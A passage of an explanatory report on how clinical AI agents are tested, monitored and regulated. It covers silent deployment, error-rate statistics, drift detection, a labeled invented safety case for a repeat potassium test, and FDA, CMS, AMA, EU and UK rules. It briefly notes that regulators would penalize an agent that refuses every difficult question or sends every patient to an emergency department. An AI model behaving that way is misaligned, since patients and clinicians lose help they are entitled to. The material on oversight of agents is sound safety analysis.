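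| Supervised use at one site | Whether staff can work with the agent, and which errors they stop | Whether patients do better, or how the agent performs elsewhere |
| Randomized or stepped trial | Whether care or health improves compared with usual care | Rare harms, or the effect of later versions |
| Monitoring after launch | Rare harms and gradual changes | The cause of a change, unless there is a comparison group |

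Researchers can test an agent on past records with few resources, and they can include as many dangerous cases as they can find. But a record has results only for tests that someone ordered, so a simulator must either reject the agent's requests for other tests, as MIRA's did, or generate fictional results.

In a silent deployment, the agent runs on live patient data, but clinicians don't see its output and its orders don't take effect. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this step for high-risk uses. It works less well for agents than for prediction scores. If the agent decides on Monday to stop the woman's spironolactone, she still keeps taking it, so Tuesday's potassium result reflects a treatment the agent would have ended. Silent deployment is therefore a fair test of only the agent's first decision in a case, since later decisions rely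 on data that its earlier ones could have changed.

In supervised use, a clinician approves each of the agent's actions. Researchers should count both the errors the agent proposed and those that reached patients, because the clinician will have stopped some. They should separately test handovers from the agent to a clinician. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that AI is much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at solving hard diagnostic cases. Liu and Liu propose interrupting the agent, sometimes at random and sometimes when a case is close to a safety limit. Researchers would then measure how long a clinician takes to work out what the agent has done and accept responsibility for the unfinished tasks.

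A trial can randomize patients, clinicians or whole wards. If the same physician treats patients with and without the agent, they may apply habits learned from the agent to both groups, which is a reason to randomize clinicians, as Penda Health did in Kenya. In a stepped trial, every ward eventually gets the agent, in random order. Researchers compare wards already using it with wards still waiting, and adjust for changes over time, such as a winter rise in pneumonia. If the vendor replaces the model halfway through, the later wards test a different agent.

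A randomized trial doesn't help if it measures the wrong outcome. Duke University's Scout searches a patient's record and answers questions about it. In a randomized trial across seven specialties, it cut the time clinicians needed for a task by 37.6%, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026). The paper's account of Scout's limited launch covers how staff used the tool, but not what happened to patients. Saving time is a reasonable goal for a search tool, but it would be weak evidence for letting an agent change a patient's medication.

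Not every action needs all five stages. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* recommends requiring more stages when the possible consequences are more serious or harder for staff to reverse. An agent that books routine visits could probably skip the randomized trial, but one that starts blood thinners should go through it.

### What the reporting standards ask for

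Reporting standards list what researchers should disclose. They don't set a pass mark for the agent, so a study of a dangerous agent can comply with every item.

*Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022) introduced DECIDE-AI, which covers early, small-scale use in live care. According to the paper, studies at this stage should measure actual clinical performance, check safety, examine how people use the system and prepare for larger trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of randomized trials, and CONSORT-AI covers their results. For diagnostic accuracy, which researchers can measure on past records or in silent trials, *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists STARD-AI (2025). TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop or evaluate language models.

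Researchers often leave out what hospitals most need to know. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports of randomized trials against CONSORT-AI.

| What the report should describe | Reports that did so fully |
|---|---|
| The output of the AI system | 94.6% |
| Errors and how researchers identified them | 36.5% |
| The version of the AI system | 23.0% |
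| How the trial handled poor or missing input data | 0% |

The scoring was strict. For example, a report got credit for the version only if it also covered whether the version changed during the trial. Some items also fit language models badly, because CONSORT-AI's developers had in mind data such as scans, whose quality researchers can check in advance. The item on missing data still matters a great deal for an agent, since a failed search can make a patient look healthy. Ko and colleagues also found that only 27% of the reports gave the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), which is not a CONSORT-AI item.

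There still seems to be no established reporting-guideline extension for clinical agents. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*, an index of planned guidelines outside the main study types, listed none for clinical agents among its AI entries in August 2026. Tayebi Arasteh, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed REFINE, a checklist for medical studies of large language models and similar general-purpose models, but its scope is wider than agents.

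Three papers propose what researchers should document about an agent. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) asks studies to report the model's version, the dates when researchers used it, the settings that control how it generates text, and an auditable record of every tool call. *AGENT-O* (2026) offers a standard "Agent Card" that describes a system's design, evidence and limits in a form that software can search. It also found that papers reported their benchmarks more completely than how the agent ran or who governed it. The nursing review asks researchers to state in the protocol which data and tools the agent may use, what it may do, when it must stop and who can overrule it.

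### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an agent has handled *n* cases without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
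| 56, as in the review of MIRA's prescriptions | About 5% |
| 250, if the first phase of Utah's pilot ends without an error | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound. But a hospital that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year can't tell from 250 clean renewals whether to expect no harmful renewals or 1,200.

An agent must be much better than the target error rate of 1 in 10,000 to have a good chance of passing a test that requires 30,000 cases without an error. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing, while an agent with a tenth of that error rate has a 74% chance. If the agent makes one error, it takes about 47,000 cases in total to show with the same confidence that its error rate is below the target.

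The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss 30% of errors, the hospital needs about 43,000 apparently clean cases instead of 30,000. The cases must also be independent, because twelve monthly renewals for one patient provide much less information than renewals for twelve patients.

Trials are usually far too small to settle questions about rare harm. The median trial in Ko and colleagues' review had 100 participants, and even if nobody in a trial that size was harmed, the true rate of harm could be about 3%. A trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 1 to 2 per 1,000 patients.

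Tests on past records can cover 30,000 cases, but they measure wrong decisions rather than injuries, so some uncertainty about rare harm will remain at launch. This is a good reason to start with actions that staff can reverse, and to widen an agent's permissions only as it handles more cases without incident.

### Why one average isn't enough

In this invented example, an agent makes 10,000 decisions about potassium and gets 99.3% of them right.

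| Patients | Decisions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal kidney function | 9,000 | 27 | 0.3% |
| Reduced kidney function | 960 | 33 | 3.4% |
| Recent kidney transplant | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 70 | 0.7% |

The agent's average performance mostly reflects the patients who are easiest to manage. Even if the agent had made no errors in the 40 transplant cases, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as about 7%. A hospital could reasonably exclude transplant patients until it has tested the agent on more of them.

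US health systems used a score to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score predicted future healthcare costs, and less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

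Checking accuracy by race wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the score predicted costs about equally well in both groups, and costs were the wrong outcome to predict. An agent rewarded for agreeing with past clinicians could have the same flaw if those clinicians undertreated some patients, so researchers should compare groups on health outcomes too.

Performance also varies between hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse in Michigan than its developer had reported. Thousands of cases from one hospital show only how an agent performs there. An agent that works well at five randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 45% of all hospitals, by the same calculation as before (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

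Some presentations are both rare and dangerous. If one refill request in 2,000 comes from a patient with early signs of a severe drug reaction, a silent deployment with 10,000 requests will include about five of them. Researchers need to add such cases deliberately. If an agent handles 300 of them without error, its error rate on cases like those is at most about 1%, though real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also calls for representative, consecutive patients, which is the right sample for estimating everyday performance. Combining the two samples would produce an average that measures neither everyday performance nor performance on the rare, dangerous cases.

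### When the agent changes

A new base model, prompt or tool can change an agent's decisions, so the old evidence may no longer apply. *Agentic AI in medicine* warns that proprietary models may change without notice. A hospital should therefore require the vendor to keep the version fixed, and should run the same test cases every day to detect unannounced changes.

Newer isn't always better. On PhysicianBench, Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than the older Claude Opus 4.6.

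A hospital could match the retesting to the change:

| What changed | What to retest before the agent acts alone again |
|---|---|
| Base model | All past and constructed cases, then a new silent deployment |
| Prompt or guideline documents | All past and constructed cases |
| Tool, EHR connection or test code | Searches, units, failed connections and confirmation of orders |
| Permitted drugs, doses or patients | The new permission, starting with supervised use |
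| Hospital | Silent deployment and supervised use at the new site |

It's best to run the old and new versions of an agent on the same cases. If both get 980 of 1,000 right, they may have made the same 20 errors or 20 different ones. Clinicians can then focus on the decisions that differ, which is much less work than reviewing all 1,000.

Models can change several times a year, so repeating a randomized trial after every update would be impractical. But without repeat trials, the evidence soon describes a system that no longer exists. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* describes a compromise from Rosenthal and colleagues, who would let developers update a model during a trial while researchers monitor it continuously. This keeps the evidence current, but each version is tested on fewer patients, which makes rare harms even harder to rule out.

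### Detecting drift before the outcomes arrive

An agent's performance can also drift when its software stays the same, because patients, laboratory codes and staff habits change. If a bad prescription renewal leads to a hospital admission two months later, a hospital that relies on admissions to detect errors won't find this one until then.

Earlier signs to look for include the share of searches that return nothing, the share of cases the agent hands over, the share of its orders that clinicians reject, and the number of overdue follow-up tests. Suppose an agent normally hands over 25% of 500 cases a week. Chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than four percentage points, so a fall to 15% needs an immediate explanation. The patients may have been simpler that week, or the agent may have stopped recognizing difficult cases.

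Clinicians should also audit a random sample of decisions soon after the agent makes them. They can track the results with a cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control. To detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%, the hospital keeps a running score. Each error adds ln(0.03/0.01), about 1.10, and each correct decision subtracts about 0.02, but the score never falls below zero. About 54 correct decisions cancel out one error, so the score builds up when several errors occur close together.

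If the alarm is set at 4 and clinicians audit 100 decisions a week, the hospital will detect the rise after about 260 decisions on average, or just under three weeks. False alarms will occur about once every 8,400 decisions, or roughly every year and a half. Suspending an agent after three errors in a week is a simpler rule and would detect the rise about a week sooner, but it would give a false alarm about every three months.

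Liu and Liu also point out that comparing an agent only with its own past can't reveal a defect that was there from the first day. They recommend following a similar group of patients managed by humans at the same time. If a harmful pattern appears, the hospital should restrict the agent while investigating, without waiting for proof that the agent caused the pattern.

### A safety case for one repeat blood test

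A safety case uses this evidence to justify giving an agent a particular permission. Narrower permissions are easier to justify. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting an AI system act alone on a defined subset of cases while it only supports clinicians on the rest.

Suppose a hospital wants its potassium agent to order repeat tests without approval. The claim might be that, for adults at this hospital who are not on dialysis, the agent can order one repeat test within 24 hours of a potassium result above 5.5, at least as safely as under current practice. For results of 6.0 or higher, ordinary software also pages a physician, so the woman with a potassium of 6.1 wouldn't depend on the agent alone. The evidence below is invented.

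| Test | Result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 past results above 5.5 | No orders for the wrong patient or for patients on dialysis | The true rate could be 0.1%, and live data may be messier |
| 300 constructed emergencies | The agent handed over all 300 | It could miss 1%, or more if real cases are less clear |
| 600 live results in silent deployment | The agent missed 6 that had an unfamiliar test code. After a fix, it missed none of the next 600 | It could still miss 0.5% |
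| 400 supervised orders | A physician reviewed 392 repeat results within four hours | All 8 late reviews were at weekends |

The main danger of ordering the repeat test is that the problem will look solved while nobody is responsible for the result, as in the warfarin example. The needle is a minor risk by comparison. Liu and Liu propose a ledger of unfinished obligations. Each obligation has a deadline and a named owner, and the agent can't close it by itself. Here, the repeat test would stay open until a physician had reviewed the result and arranged any follow-up. Given the late reviews, until the hospital has arranged weekend cover, it might let the agent act alone only on weekdays.

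The safety case also lists the conditions for withdrawing permission:

- The agent orders a test for the wrong patient.
- The laboratory connection fails.
- More than 2% of repeat results in a month wait over four hours for review.
- The cumulative error score reaches its alarm level.
- The vendor changes the base model.

Any of these would return the agent to human-confirmed execution. Under Liu and Liu's proposal, a person would then have to grant permission to act without confirmation again, for a stated scope and period, even if the agent's numbers improved. They want developers to supply evidence about each version and the hospital to be responsible for the safety case, because only the hospital knows whether someone is available to review the results. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework makes care safer.

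After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, a review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A hospital should therefore ask someone who didn't build or buy the agent to look for evidence that it is unsafe. Goodman and Morgan warn that such independent work depends on data that companies share only voluntarily.

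## What do regulators and medical associations require?

The law that binds clinical AI agents in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom today is mostly medical device law, and most of it predates software that can plan its own steps. In the US, software can fall outside the device rules if it only advises a clinician, but generally not if it acts on a patient. The most detailed American plans for agents, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Medicare agency and the American Medical Association, are not binding.

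### When US law treats software as a device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device broadly enough to include software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four criteria from that definition. The criteria are binding law, and the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance does not bind the FDA or companies, but a company that departs from it risks a dispute with the agency.

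The table applies the criteria to the woman with a potassium of 6.1.

| To stay outside device law, the software must | The potassium agent passes if it | It fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Uses the laboratory's result and the written ECG report | Analyses the ECG tracing |
| Work with medical information | Reads her medicine list and a clinical guideline | Relies on data with no accepted relevance to her care |
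| Support a health professional or recommend options | Suggests next steps to her physician | Advises the woman herself, or replaces the physician's judgment |
| Let the professional review the basis for its advice independently | Shows the results and the guideline it used | Supports a decision too urgent for anyone to check |

Under the first criterion, image models, including the ones MedRAX calls, are devices when a company sells them for medical use. Software that analyses repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, because those readings form a pattern, whereas a single laboratory glucose result is medical information.

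Urgency is harder to judge. The FDA says device law doesn't cover software that flags low potassium when a physician prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. But a potassium level of 6.1 may need a decision within hours, and the agency doesn't accept that a clinician can independently review advice on a "critical, time-sensitive" decision. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

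The fourth criterion concerns what the software is designed to allow, which may differ from what clinicians do with it. Software can satisfy this criterion without anyone having measured whether clinicians catch its errors. The dermatology physicians who could check CORA's citations still often gave up correct answers. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for its strict view of urgent decisions.

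### What the January guidance relaxed

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation was a device, so developers had to offer a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. It gives the example of software that recommends a particular antibiotic after considering a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

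This is enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA has chosen not to apply the rules and could reverse that choice without a new law. Covington points out that the FDA didn't change its interpretation of the statute or define "clinically appropriate". In the potassium case, a physician might stop the spironolactone, halve the dose or wait for the repeat test. Software that offered only stopping the drug might not qualify.

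The FDA also extended its enforcement discretion to software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, provided a professional reviews and finalizes it. If the software also analyses the scan, the FDA still intends to oversee it as a device.

The FDA left its other limits mostly unchanged. Software that gives recommendations to patients still meets the definition of a device, although the agency may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products under other policies. The FDA didn't explain how the criteria apply to chatbots for clinicians or to prescription renewals written by AI.

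### Why acting is treated differently

The 2016 exclusion covers software that supports a professional or gives recommendations. An agent that places an order without approval does neither, so an A3 agent that treats disease doesn't fit the exclusion, however accurate it is. One practical reason for the distinction is that a clinician can reject wrong advice before it harms the patient, but doesn't have that chance when the agent acts without approval.

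It is less clear how the guidance treats agents at A2. It places outside device law software that offers a clinician standard order sets to choose from, but it doesn't directly address an agent that investigates a case for several minutes and then queues one finished order. If the physician only clicks to approve that order and has no time to check it, it is hard to argue that the agent merely supports a decision.

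The FDA assesses each function of a product separately, so some functions can be devices while others aren't. The potassium agent could be allowed to display old results without regulation but need authorization to stop a drug. Booking an ordinary visit is administrative work, which Congress separately excluded from the definition of a device.

### Can software lawfully renew a prescription?

Utah waived state rules for Doctronic's renewal pilot, but a state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, the law professor who criticized the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, distinguishes two federal legal questions in an interview with Technology Networks. The first is whether the system is a device that needs FDA review. It deals directly with patients and decides whether to renew a prescription, so it appears to be a device under FDA guidance. Gerke says it doesn't appear to have been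 reviewed.

Federal law requires the prescriber to authorize a refill and describes a prescriber as a "practitioner licensed by law". Gerke takes this to mean a licensed human.

The federal statute leaves licensing to the states, which is how nurse practitioners and some pharmacists gained the power to prescribe. Utah could argue that it may extend the same power to software. Doctronic could also argue that the physician who adopts the renewal protocol is the prescriber, much as one physician's standing order can cover vaccinations for many people. But waiving a rule isn't the same as granting a license, and a physician who has never heard of a patient has barely authorized that patient's renewal.

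Whether the AI may prescribe is hardly an issue while a physician approves each renewal, because a licensed person makes the decision. It becomes a pressing issue when renewals go to the pharmacy first and physicians check them later. The FDA has so far taken no action against the pilot, but that doesn't make the pilot lawful, and a later administration could take a different view.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorized the product. The bill is weak evidence for the strict reading that current law doesn't allow this, since legislators also write bills to settle doubts about existing law.

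### The FDA's two axes of risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA says the paper is not draft or final guidance, does not change policy, and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper is still the agency's most detailed account of how it might evaluate an AI agent.

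The paper suggests rating each function on two axes: how independently it acts, and how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis, and the table adds examples from the potassium case.

| Position | Potassium example |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Shows a 12% risk of dangerous potassium within a week |
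| Informational, action-directing | Tells the woman to go to an emergency department now |
| Action-taking, supervised by a health professional | Prepares the order to stop spironolactone, which a physician must approve |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Stops the spironolactone without asking |

A hospital would still have to define supervision, which can mean that a physician approves every order or audits a tenth of them afterwards. The two arrangements offer the patient very different protection.

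The second axis lets the FDA distinguish between autonomous actions by how dangerous they are. In the paper's example, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where an error can cause a fatal bleed. Information can also be dangerous, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the agency puts advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on the grid and advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy low.

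Several factors could move a function up the grid. Patients may be less able than clinicians to spot a wrong answer, and generalists less able than specialists. Measurements can carry more risk than they seem to, because users often can't check them. A chatbot that starts with general information may end up telling someone what to do, so the FDA is considering assessing whole conversations. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't make it less directive.

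In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation specialist Adrienne Lenz (2026) compares the grid with the standard method for assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lenz explains that the grid's first axis stands in for probability, because greater autonomy leaves fewer chances for a person to stop an error. How well it does so depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If physicians miss most of an agent's errors, the supervised agent belongs closer to the autonomous one than its position on the grid indicates.

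### Testing an agent like a clinician

The FDA is considering an approach to generative AI like the one used for physicians, because nobody can test every sentence a user might type. Medical schools and licensing boards can't test a physician on every possible patient either, so they test knowledge, watch the physician work under supervision and check again later.

The first stage is benchmarking, or running standard tests outside patient care. The paper proposes ten elements in four groups, according to Innolitics, and developers would use those relevant to their device.

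| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the permitted task, and expressing uncertainty when it is warranted |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and converting units, and communicating clearly |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers across repeated runs and rewordings, and across different groups of patients |
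| Agentic conduct | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, and stopping for a human before an irreversible action |

The list covers many failures researchers have already found, such as confused units and answers that change from one run to the next. It also penalizes excessive caution, so an agent that refused every difficult question or sent every patient to an emergency department would do badly.

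The test would apply to the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it. A high score for the underlying LLM wouldn't be enough, because the prompt, the tools and the connection to the EHR all affect what the agent does. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data, may have become too easy or may not represent real patients.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks that the device performs as intended in realistic conditions. The paper lists five methods, in order of increasing rigor: past records, silent deployment, conversations with actors, clinicians' judgments of real cases, and a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial. Developers would justify their choice of method based on the device's risk, and some wouldn't need a prospective study.

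Open-ended questions often have no single correct answer, so the FDA has to decide what to compare a device's answers with. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), the options include a reference answer, a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of typical clinicians in practice. The FDA also asks whether to test the clinician and the software as a team, and whether the right comparison is sometimes the care a patient would get without the device, such as a long wait for a specialist or no treatment. These choices could determine whether an agent passes. For example, Utah's renewal agent might look worse than a careful physician with the full record, but better than leaving a patient without medication.

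The people who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA says it would expect the same of an LLM grader. Ghafouri's experiment showed that an independent judge would also need to see more than the agent's final answer.

### Less evidence before launch, more afterwards

In the most contested part of the paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after launch. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after every major change, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift.

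Innolitics, a company that helps developers through FDA review, argues strongly for accepting less evidence before launch in exchange for monitoring afterward. It says a study before launch tests one version of a device on one group of patients, months before the device is in use, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring, it says, can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics would benefit commercially from the change, but its main technical point is sound, because trials rarely reveal uncommon harms and models change often.

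Monitoring detects harm after patients have suffered it, sometimes months later. Relying on it therefore makes more sense for an action that staff can reverse and whose effects appear quickly, such as a small insulin change, than for starting an anticoagulant.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. She writes that earlier guidance already allowed data collected after launch to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She thinks most of the proposals for testing before launch fit existing procedures, but the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority. She also objects that the paper discusses how to test a device without first explaining how developers should specify what a device with such variable output is supposed to do.

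Other objections published before comments closed on October 19 concern what the FDA's discussion paper leaves out. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device risk. Formal rules may also take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

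Updates are a particular problem for devices built on another company's model. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for certain changes in advance, so that those changes don't need a new application. But the model's developer might change the model without the manufacturer asking. The FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency about training data, known failures and update notices. It asks what would persuade them, since they have little incentive to disclose this information.

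Regulators ask separate questions about agents but have no separate rules for them. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights agents that control other medical devices. For example, if an agent that adjusts an insulin pump's settings made an error, the pump could deliver the wrong dose even though it was working correctly.

Sources disagree about how many generative AI devices are on the market. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics says that UpDoc's insulin system was cleared on December 23, 2025, and that it uses an LLM to handle the conversation and a fixed protocol to handle the insulin. If Innolitics is right, the two accounts may differ mainly over whether such a product counts as a generative AI device.

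### "Better than today" or "earned through evidence"

On November 13, 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, published a roadmap for what the Trump administration calls clinical super intelligence. The roadmap sets a "better than today" standard, according to the National Law Review (2026). CMS wants to start with low-risk uses, pay for results in chronic and preventive care, and replace differing state rules with a national standard. The roadmap is non-binding, but CMS decides what Medicare pays for, so its preferences may influence hospitals well before any new rule does.

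The best argument for this standard starts with the harm that ordinary care already does. Reviewers found treatment errors in about half of the visits in Nairobi's clinics, and many people in Utah have no regular physician. If regulators demand near-perfection from an agent but nothing similar from the care it would replace, the delay can harm patients. Regulators may give these patients too little weight because nobody records that they were harmed by the lack of an agent.

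The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, published a framework for clinical agents on October 13. In the framework, which isn't binding either, the AMA writes that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". According to Kallur's summary for the National Law Review, the AMA asks clinicians to examine four things: what the AI does; what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails; what it may do and under whose oversight; and who is accountable. Clinicians should revisit the evidence and the permissions as the system or its results change.

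The best case for the AMA's position is that plausible medical software has often disappointed when measured, as the Epic Sepsis Model did. An agent can also repeat one mistake across thousands of patients before anyone notices, which a single physician can't do. Requiring evidence first limits how many patients such a mistake can affect. Physicians' professional and financial interest in keeping authority over care doesn't invalidate this argument.

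The two standards are compatible in principle, because CMS's "better than today" describes how well an agent must perform and the AMA's standard covers who must prove it. Taken literally, CMS's test is demanding. If physicians make a harmful error in 0.1% of renewals, an agent would have to complete about 3,000 renewals without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse. Someone would also have to measure today's error rate, which hospitals seldom do.

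The main disagreement is over what to allow before those numbers exist. The National Law Review infers from CMS's emphasis on monitoring that the agency may support early adoption while some risks remain. Under the AMA's principle, an agent without evidence would not yet have any clinical authority.

CMS also bases its optimism on weak evidence. The roadmap cites MAI-DxO's lead over physicians on difficult published cases, which is little help in judging whether an agent would improve an ordinary visit. CMS does acknowledge invented information, uneven performance across patient groups, privacy risks and commercial conflicts of interest.

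A sensible "better than today" standard would specify whose current care the agent is compared with. An agent might be better than no care for someone without a physician but worse than usual care for a transplant patient with a specialist team.

Congress could write a standard into law, but the PATIENT AI Act is still a Senate draft, so it neither permits an agent to act nor imposes duties on anyone.

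### The European Union

Two sets of binding rules apply to clinical AI agents in the EU. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, classifies software by the harm its errors could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organization called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold.

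EU law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for advice that a clinician can review. The same potassium advisor could therefore fall outside device law in the US but need assessment by a notified body in the EU.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds to the requirements of medical device law. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Its maker must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to override or stop the system and must be made aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act is designed to let the same notified body check both sets of requirements, so that a company doesn't need two separate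 approvals.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices. For uses that the AI Act lists directly, the duties start on December 2, 2027. Emergency patient triage is on that list, so a triage agent may have to comply by the earlier date. Device law applies to all of these products in the meantime.

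In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Device makers had complained of duplicate rules. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the proposal.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute. In Great Britain, an agent with a medical purpose is a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. These rules derive from older EU law, and some software that the EU now places in a higher class is still in their lowest class. Manufacturers can certify most devices in that class themselves. The MHRA has said it intends to classify such software more strictly. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

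Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. The MHRA runs AI Airlock, a program in which companies and regulators test how existing rules work for particular AI products. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. The 2002 regulations remain binding until ministers and Parliament change them.

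England already requires something close to the safety case that Liu and Liu propose. Two NHS standards require the makers of health software and the organizations that deploy it to document its hazards in a clinical safety case and appoint a qualified clinician to oversee that work. Neither standard was written specifically for agents, but a hospital could use its safety case to record which orders an agent may place and who receives its unfinished tasks.

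### Who is liable when an agent errs?

If a physician approves an agent's order for more potassium and the patient's heart stops, American courts would probably start with ordinary malpractice law and ask whether a reasonably careful physician would have approved the order. The software's recommendation isn't a defence by itself. The hospital can also be liable for its staff's negligence, and possibly for buying an unsuitable agent or giving reviewers too little time.

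Courts have had few chances to apply these principles to AI. In a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found little case law on injuries from medical AI, so they reasoned largely from cases about older software. Kevin Tobia and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 2,000 US adults acting as jurors judged physicians who followed AI advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. Participants did not similarly favour physicians who rejected advice to give unusual care. A jury might react differently after a trial than these participants did to a short written case.

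Suing the vendor can be harder. Product liability law can make a manufacturer responsible for a defect, but some US courts have hesitated to treat software as a product. Whether a patient can sue may also depend on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device cleared because it was similar to an existing one. If Congress or the FDA creates a new review route for agents, the wording of the rules could decide whether injured patients can sue. A national standard that overrides state rules, as CMS proposes, might also override some of the state law that patients rely on.

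At A3, no clinician approves the individual order, so the case would depend on who set the limits, who tested the agent and who was supposed to monitor it. The AMA wants responsibility to be based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm. Under that principle, a physician who had ten seconds to check an order would bear less blame than the hospital that allowed only ten seconds. But this is a recommendation, and a contract may already require the hospital to compensate the vendor. Hospitals should check for such clauses before they allow an agent to act.

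The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes that proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the patient shows that it is likely. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so negligence claims against clinicians and hospitals still depend on each country's law. In the UK, it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which the Law Commission is reviewing.
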